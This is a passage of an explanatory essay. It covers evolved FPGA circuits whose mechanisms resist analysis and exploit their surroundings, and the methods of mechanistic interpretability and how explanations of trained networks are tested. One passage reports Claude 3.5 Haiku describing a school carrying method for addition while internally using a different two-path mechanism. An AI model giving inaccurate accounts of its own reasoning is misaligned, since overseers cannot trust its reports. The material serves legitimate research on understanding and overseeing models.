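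The remaining possibility was that pulses too brief to show up at an outside pin were circulating inside the chip. To test this, they built a "glitch catcher" from two spare cells. This small circuit changes state and stays changed if even a very brief pulse reaches it. It detected nothing in any of the loops during the input pulse.

They then tried to reproduce the behaviour in a simulation and in a copy built from separate chips with similar relative delays. Neither distinguished the two tones, although the simulation covered a wide range of delays and stray capacitances. The simulation did confirm that the circuit becomes static within a few tens of nanoseconds. A failed copy is weak evidence on its own, because it may differ from the original in some irrelevant way. But the two failures, together with the temperature results, suggest that the timing relies on a property of the FPGA that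 the logic diagram does not represent.

Thompson and Layzell also found the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. This was further evidence against circulating pulses, because the mutations had not changed how the loops were built.

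Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit and could then explain most of the process. When the input goes high, the logic stops in a fixed state. When the input falls again, part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a steady output, and the loop in part C holds that output until the next pulse ends. They could reproduce what B and C do in simulation.

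They could not explain how the length of the pulse affects part A's starting state. They ruled out circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a component hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but had not confirmed it.

### What the analysis settled

An engineer might reasonably hesitate to use a circuit whose timer nobody can identify. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour because of their own internal dynamics, and tests that last five seconds would almost certainly miss this. Thompson and Layzell concluded, without knowing what the timer was, that long-term faults of this kind were "highly unlikely" in their circuit. Every high half-cycle of the input forces the logic into the same fixed state, so a disturbance in the logic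 cannot build up over hours or days.

That conclusion falls short of a guarantee. The reset applies to the logic states, but it cannot affect whatever quantity records the pulse's length, or the circuit would not work. The argument also doesn't cover temperature changes or ageing of the chip, which can shift the boundary frequencies. Still, the analysts answered a question that mattered for using the circuit, even though their explanation was incomplete.

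Popular accounts often leave out this later work and say that Thompson had no idea how the circuit worked, or that disconnected cells influenced it by magnetism. The first claim was close to the truth for a time, and Layzell wrote in January 1998 that nobody knew precisely how the discriminator worked. *Circuit Shorts* (2021), an item in the electronics magazine *Elektor*, still highlights the apparently unnecessary parts that proved essential.

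The later analysis largely explains the grey cells. They all lie on or beside the routes that carry signals from part A to parts B and C, and the circuit is very sensitive to delays on those routes. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip, so the grey cells fine-tune delays. The one at the bottom right was never fully disconnected, since two active signals pass through it. Thompson and Layzell did not show how a neighbouring cell physically alters a delay, so their work does not demonstrate magnetic coupling.

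### Circuits that use their surroundings

An evolved circuit may rely on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered completely. The best circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

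The dependence can extend beyond the chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve 25 kHz oscillators from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's frequency. Random transistor networks hardly ever oscillate, so to get the search started, Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

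Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used radio signals from nearby computers, apparently by amplifying them, and the signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The tracks of the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that such an input needs. Bringing a hand near many of the non-oscillating circuits raised their output voltage, which was consistent with this explanation.

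The instruments sometimes became part of a circuit. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, because they were using it as a path to zero volts. He confirmed this with a simulation in which the circuit worked with an ordinary resistance in place of the oscilloscope. This is stronger evidence than anyone has for the timer in the tone discriminator, because Layzell both removed the suspected cause and replaced it with an equivalent.

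Some oscillators were harder to explain. They stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only this order produced.

These dependencies are unstated assumptions that a requirement should list. An analyst therefore has to treat the room, the power supply and the measuring equipment as possible parts of the mechanism, and vary each one. The breeder can also vary them during the search. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that circuits dependent on one set of conditions would score badly. He did not claim this was certain to work, because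 no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

Research of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Experimenters need to know what every configuration bit does, and manufacturers did not publish that information for later chips. The research became possible again after programmers reverse-engineered the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

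Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used the iCE40 to evolve a circuit that emits pulses at a chosen frequency. For comparison, they designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model, where its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. But the evolved circuit gave no output on two other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on a third.

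Even on its own chip, the circuit's frequency could be off by as much as 100 Hz. The score counted how often the voltage rose past a threshold in one second, and the circuit achieved the required count with irregular dips from a steady high voltage. When Whitley and colleagues heated the chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The circuit worked normally again once the chip had cooled.

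*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) successfully repeated Thompson's experiment on an iCE40, using a set-up that can load over 130 times more circuits per second than earlier ones. This shows that the original result was not peculiar to one discontinued chip. The repetition doesn't identify the unknown timing effect in Thompson's circuit, because a circuit on different silicon may do the same task in another way.

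Other researchers now evolve larger unclocked networks for practical tasks. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues kept the wiring fixed and evolved the logic functions of 100 cells, which the chip can change in less than a microsecond. The evolved network recognised handwritten digits, each reduced to 32 bits, with almost 60% accuracy. A conventional neural network could reach at most about 87% with the same 32 bits.

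In another task, the network had to repeat a stream of bits with a delay of three steps. Evolution produced networks that did this perfectly within 250 generations. The chip had no memory component for the task, and Norman-Tenazas and colleagues attribute the memory to the capacitance and signal delays of the hardware. That is plausible, but the lack of a memory component only narrows the possibilities and does not identify the mechanism. Thompson and Layzell had a similar starting point. They needed a long series of tests to work out which parts of their circuit stored what, and they still could not explain one step.

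### Trying the tools on a known machine

We have no independent description of Thompson's circuit to check the analysis against. But analysts can test whether a method gives correct explanations by trying it on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording did this for the methods of neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017).

Jonas and Kording used a processor from the MOS 6502 family, which powered the Apple I and the Atari game system. A team of enthusiasts had chemically removed the casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the complete wiring of 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second. It is accurate enough to run the original games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them as behaviours of an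 animal whose brain was the processor.

This gives an analyst much better access than Thompson and Layzell had, since reading a simulated voltage cannot disturb the circuit. But access alone does not make the results easy to interpret. In a lesion study, a standard method in neuroscience, researchers look at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. The equivalent here is to disable a transistor and see which games still run. If disabling one transistor stops one game and leaves the other two unaffected, that result alone does not show that the transistor is specific to that game.

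However, a processor has no parts for individual games. Its circuits perform general operations, such as adding two numbers or moving a value from one place to another, and the transistor may belong to an operation that only one of the three games uses. The lesion correctly shows that the game depends on the transistor, but it reveals little about what the transistor does. The label is misleading because the behaviours tested were whole games. An analyst who tested short programs, each using a single operation, would come much closer to the right answer, but would have to know or guess what the operations were.

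Lesion studies can fairly be defended as a way to decide where to look, even though they shouldn't be expected to give a complete explanation. Thompson used clamping this way, to reduce 100 cells to 32. The explanation came later, and the most informative test was probably the single pulse, which showed that the circuit was doing something simpler than the task it had evolved to perform.

A method that worked on a microprocessor might still fail on an evolved system, because an evolved system need not consist of separate parts with separate jobs. Thompson's circuit did have parts with recognisable roles, but the logic diagram that revealed them did not show the physical effect that did the timing.

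## Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour in a trained network

An analyst can access a neural network as well as Jonas and Kording could access their simulated processor, because the computer running the network can record or overwrite any weight or activation exactly. The analysis is difficult because a large language model has billions of parts, and a single part often has no distinct function. Typically, the analyst chooses a behaviour and a set of inputs, finds the parts that matter, works out what they represent, proposes an algorithm, and uses it to predict the result of a new intervention.

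Most of this work concerns *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Attention layers update these vectors by moving information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) update them by processing each position separately with many simple units, called neurons. The network then turns the last token's final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

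### Choosing inputs and finding the parts that matter

A behaviour such as "writes correct Python" is too broad to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead used 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the network has to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. The matching prompts differ only in the opening mark, so any difference between the two runs must come from that mark.

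An analyst can find out which parts the behaviour needs by using *ablation*, which fixes a part's activation at a constant so that it no longer carries information about the input. Zero is the simplest constant, but setting a neuron to 0 when its activation is usually near 5 may disrupt later computation. Mean ablation reduces this disruption by using the part's average activation over many ordinary inputs.

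*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt. Suppose the two prompts are "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same words with Oakland in place of Dallas. The right completions are Austin and Sacramento. The analyst saves the activations from a run on the Oakland prompt, then runs the Dallas prompt and overwrites one activation, such as the vector at the city's position after the tenth layer, with its saved value. If the output changes to Sacramento, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information travels.

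The resulting map depends on which pair of prompts the analyst chooses. Both prompts ask for a capital, so the parts that register this request have similar activations in both runs, and patching them changes little. To find these parts, the analyst would need another pair, perhaps one prompt about the capital and one about the governor. Ablation may show that these parts are necessary, but like the transistor lesions in the microprocessor, it doesn't show what they contribute.

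### Decoding what the parts represent

Neurons in language models are typically *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so a feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, or a direction in activation space.

An analyst who suspects that a feature is present can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's activations. A typical probe computes σ(w · h + b), where h is the vector of activations, w and b are learned parameters, and σ turns the result into a probability. Probes take little compute to train, but they need labelled examples, so they can find only features that someone thought to label. The network may not use the features they find.

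A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f usually has many more entries than x. Each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ gives its direction. In the standard version, training minimises

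‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the gap between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this term, the autoencoder could rebuild x from an unreadable mixture of hundreds of entries. Designers fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

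The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. If x consists of a single feature with strength 3 and λ is 1, the total is lowest at f = 2.5, so the autoencoder understates the feature's strength. With the same λ, a feature with strength 0.4 disappears. Lowering λ reduces these errors but leaves more features active at once, which makes the result harder to read. Barez and colleagues list other failures of sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training is repeated from a different random seed.

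An autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network but not how the network computes the next ones. A *transcoder* has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce that layer's output. The analyst can then trace which features produce which others. But a transcoder may compute the right output differently from the network, so the analyst still has to test the traced connections by intervening on the original network.

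### A network that learned to add

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies the whole procedure to a small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The network's task is addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, the network soon got those pairs right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

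The network turns addition into rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding 113 to a number moves it round the circle by exactly k full turns, back to the same point, so sums wrap round automatically. The network then combines the two inputs by the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

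and scores each candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would total 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would total about 1.4.

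Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves, to the table that converts each number into a vector. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and later layers use five of them. The pattern suggested that the network represents numbers as points on circles, but it didn't show that the network adds angles.

The weights from the neurons to the output scores gave more direct evidence. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. The account also fits most neurons individually. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

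The researchers then changed the network to see whether these descriptions matched what it relied on:

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

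A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of about 4.73, so removing the ten directions made this network worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly. In the third and fifth rows, removing everything the explanation left out improved the network's performance, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than unchanged performance would have been.

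Once they understood the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues used saved stages of training to measure how much the network had relied on the five frequencies over time. The mechanism formed between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, as the network's answers on the training pairs came to depend increasingly on the circles. Test scores alone would not have revealed this, because the loss on unseen pairs hardly moved during that period. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers.

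All this took considerable manual work on one small network with a single task, and it depended on choosing the right way to decode the activations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how a poor choice can mislead. Earlier researchers had applied the same Fourier transform to networks that learned multiplication, found a jumble of all frequencies, and concluded that the algorithm was less interpretable. The jumble came from the transform, which suits addition. The network turns multiplication into addition with logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁶, which is 1. A transform that suits multiplication revealed a few clear frequencies again. Periodic features also occur outside language-style networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image-generating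 network that had learned to add.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

Transformers trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. Both placed the numbers on circles, but only one added by rotating angles, an algorithm they named the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it could not vary how much information it took from each input. It used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

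The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, and the network identifies the answer from that line. The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

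The Clock has to multiply quantities derived from a and b, which the attention layer can do. The Pizza needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The extra factor in the Pizza's score should make the network less accurate when its inputs lie nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, although the sums differ. Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by reducing the network's number vectors to a single circle. Accuracy in the constant-attention network fell to 32.8%, with no correct answers at certain values of a − b. With three circles, which are weak at different values of a − b, accuracy was 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

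On the isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. An analyst who had found the circles and knew only the Clock could easily have accepted it as the explanation and attributed the remaining variance to noise. Telling the two algorithms apart required tests on which they made different predictions, because the circles were consistent with both.

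Zhong and colleagues also varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. They found sharp boundaries between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used no circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a common algorithm at a more abstract level. Even if this is right, an analyst still needs the more detailed description to predict which inputs will cause errors.

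### Attribution graphs in a language model

A language model has no single task and no short list of possible inputs, so researchers usually explain one response at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to cover all the MLP layers together. For each prompt, they used it to build a substitute for the model and an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how strongly one feature affects another. They removed the weak nodes and edges and manually grouped features with related meanings.

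In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas leads to Texas, and the Texas and "capital" features together lead to Austin. There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from the Oakland prompt, it answered Sacramento. This resembles activation patching, except that they swapped one group of features instead of a whole activation.

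Not every such intervention is an independent test, because the technique Lindsey and colleagues used guarantees that some effects on features in the earlier layers agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results.

The model added 36 and 59 by a less expected method, which used two paths. One estimates the size of the sum as "near 92". The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that longer prompt showed the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to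 give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned its own way of adding through a separate process. Researchers therefore have to explain a model's account of its method like any other output, and can't read the mechanism from it.

The feature for last digits 6 and 9 also allowed a good test on unfamiliar material. It was active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is the sum of the volume number, which ends in 6, and the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, so it ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account of the feature implied.

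Sometimes the graphs contradicted the researchers' expectations. They had thought the model would choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line of verse. But after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the next line. Changing those features at the line break altered the next line's final word, but changing them at other positions did not. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined.

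These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism. The graphs include error nodes, which nobody can interpret, for everything the transcoder fails to reconstruct. They also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they show that information moved between two words but not why the model attended from one to the other. Because both the errors and the attention patterns change with the prompt, a graph for a prompt about Dallas doesn't establish how the model answers questions about capitals in general.

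### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers can make a network's mechanisms easier to find by training it to have fewer connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each task, they then searched for the smallest set of parts that could perform it after mean ablation had removed everything else. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

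The circuit for closing quoted text has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes one quantity for whether the opening mark is a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention layer uses the first quantity to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the output.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets, which led to two predictions. The model should treat a simple list as nested if an earlier comment contains an unmatched opening bracket, and it should treat a very long nested list as simple because the same brackets make up a smaller share of the text. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions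 in the full model. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse model revealed a fault in dense models that had not themselves been analysed.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of frontier models. The three circuits they explained in detail were chosen because they seemed simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's work. In more complex tasks, concepts still spread across several nodes that also do other things, so sparse training reduces the problem of polysemantic units but doesn't remove it.

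To apply the method to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about ending a line of code with a colon. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), by other researchers, reports that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models.

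### Reading activations as words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a decoding method that needs neither labels nor a trained autoencoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds on the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion from vectors to words to an activation from an earlier layer. This works poorly in early layers, because they represent information differently from the last one. The new *Jacobian lens* corrects for the difference with a matrix for each layer:

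J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The derivative measures how a small change in the layer's activation would affect the final activation at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this derivative over positions in 1,000 prompts to get J. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the final conversion gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging separates this general tendency from the activation's effects in any one prompt.

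In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. Interventions support the lens's readings. When the model was asked to think of a sport and chose soccer, swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction made it report rugby.

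They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The expressible part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping it alone brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. Reconstruction error can therefore be a misleading measure of a decoder's quality, because a decoder could reproduce 93% of the variance in a representation and still miss the part that controls a particular behaviour.

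Some connection between the lens and the model's reports is expected, since the method selects directions by their effect on output words. The comparison is more informative because both swaps were the same size. Gurnee and colleagues liken the expressible part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for conscious access in the brain, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The part it reads never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so a concept missing from the list may still be represented elsewhere and affect the model's behaviour.

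### How complete an explanation should be

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a full account of a network. Gao and colleagues' stated goal is to understand a model's computations completely. Barez and colleagues contrast this with pragmatic interpretability, which concentrates on interventions that help with safety and judges them by measurable proxy tasks. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the addition network, and his team at Google DeepMind have argued for the pragmatic approach since 2025. Others reject the project more broadly. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott call the search for mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a 2025 commentary, cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

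A central question is whether people could understand the mechanisms in large models even with perfect tools. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The addition network doesn't answer this question because its task, unlike most uses of language, has a short mathematical solution.

The choice of method also depends on what the explanation is for. If engineers want to detect a known fault, a reliable probe may be enough, and they can measure its error rate without understanding the rest of the network. But a probe can't find a fault that nobody has thought of. Lindsey and colleagues defend open-ended exploration for this reason, and expect that forming the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. They also acknowledge that if their current methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would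 be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed the relevant computation.

On present evidence, the pragmatic side has the better case for work on frontier models, because analysts can explain only fragments of them. But the ambitious side is right that explaining fragments can't show that an unwanted mechanism is absent. As a compromise, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model, but only on a narrow range of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal. That would take far less work than explaining the whole model, although researchers would still have to choose inputs that bring out the behaviour they want to explain.

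## Testing whether a proposed mechanism is the right one

An analyst who has found a circuit and matched it to an algorithm still has only a hypothesis. The Clock formula, for instance, explained about 75% of the variance in a network that used the Pizza algorithm. The standard tests for a proposed mechanism are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work through by hand.

The example network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden units:

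h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

An output above 0.5 counts as 1, and anything lower counts as 0.

| Inputs a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an analyst proposes that h₁ represents OR (at least one input is 1), that h₂ represents AND (both inputs are 1), and that the output is "OR and not AND".

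### Removing parts

*Circuit error* is the share of inputs on which a circuit, running without the rest of the network, gives a different answer from the whole network. If the proposed circuit were h₁ alone, it would answer 1 instead of 0 for the inputs 1, 1, so its circuit error would be 1/4. An error of zero shows that the chosen parts are enough to reproduce the behaviour on the tested inputs, but it doesn't show what those parts represent.

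For language models, researchers often compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of just the top answer. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measure the *faithfulness* of a circuit by the average of

Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Here p(y) is the full model's probability for token y. To get q(y), they keep the normal activations on the circuit's connections and put activations from a corrupted input on all the others. The sum is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. They also test whether the circuit is necessary by removing it and keeping everything else. If the model can still do the task, other parts must be able to do it too.

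*Completeness* is harder to establish. A complete circuit includes every part that the model uses for the task, including backups that take over only when another part fails. An analyst can look for missing backups by removing the same few parts from both the circuit and the full model. If the model still performs the task but the circuit doesn't, the circuit is missing a part that the model uses. The number of possible combinations of parts to remove doubles with each extra part, so analysts can usually try only some of them.

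The scores also depend on what the analyst removes. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any part in the circuit, even those the search did not select. In the largest model Makou and colleagues tested, this convention raised the accuracy of a core set of connections by 85 percentage points.

### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a version in which the analyst assigns a separate group of a neural network's activations to each variable in the algorithm and gives a rule for translating those activations into the variable's values. The analyst may leave other activations out. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as making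 the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Analysts usually test this with *interchange interventions*, a form of activation patching. They run both the network and the algorithm on a "base" input, but set one variable to the value it takes on a "source" input. In the XOR example, suppose the base is 0, 0, the source is 1, 1, and the swapped variable is AND. In the algorithm, OR stays at 0 and AND becomes 1, so "OR and not AND" gives 0. In the network, h₁ stays at 0 and h₂ becomes 1, so the output is 0 − 2 = −2. That counts as 0, so the network and the algorithm agree.

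This swap also rules out another explanation, that the network outputs 1 whenever OR and AND differ. That explanation gives the right answer on all four ordinary inputs, because AND is never 1 when OR is 0. The swap creates that combination, and the network outputs 0 instead of the 1 that the explanation predicts.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree after the swap. The XOR network has 16 such pairs for each variable. The original explanation scores 16/16 and the rival 15/16, or about 0.94, so a wrong algorithm can score just below 1. The mismatches therefore deserve a closer look than the overall score. In larger networks, analysts have to sample the pairs, and a random sample of ten would miss a mistake as rare as the rival's about half the time.

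A perfect score shows that the proposed variables play their assigned roles under all the swaps tested, but another algorithm might score just as well. Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version, in which the analyst decides which interventions to include, how to weight them and how to measure disagreement, so two analysts can report different degrees of faithfulness for the same explanation.

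### Replacing what should not matter

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether the network depends on any information that the explanation leaves out. The analyst replaces the activation of each part in the explanation with that part's activation on another input, chosen at random from those that give the proposed variable the same value as the original input. For parts outside the explanation, the analyst uses activations from arbitrary inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

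If h₁ represents only OR, for example, its values 1 and 2 should be interchangeable. Setting h₁ to 2 instead of 1 for the inputs 1, 0 gives an output of 2, which still counts as 1. Setting it to 1 instead of 2 for the inputs 1, 1 gives −1, which still counts as 0. A claim that h₁ represents only the input b would fail, because it would allow the inputs 0, 0 to receive the h₁ value from 1, 0, which changes the answer to 1.

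Scrubbing cannot reject the rival explanation, because every replacement preserves the values of OR and AND, so it never produces the combination on which the two explanations differ. It is better at showing that an explanation has left out something important, since it disturbs all the omitted parts at once. But vague explanations pass too easily. For example, an explanation that treats every detail of the input as relevant to every part allows no replacements, so it passes automatically.

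### How many explanations pass

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the required tests. They looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively, beginning with one that computes XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons.

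Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit on its own, kept those with zero error, and listed every way to assign logic gates to the neurons that was consistent with their activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate algorithms and tried to match their variables to every subset of neurons. They found 159 "perfect minimal mappings", including some for each algorithm. These mappings have perfect interchange accuracy and are not contained in a larger mapping.

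They then trained networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

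Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute up to six logic gates at once, expecting the extra gates to make the networks use their activations more efficiently. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

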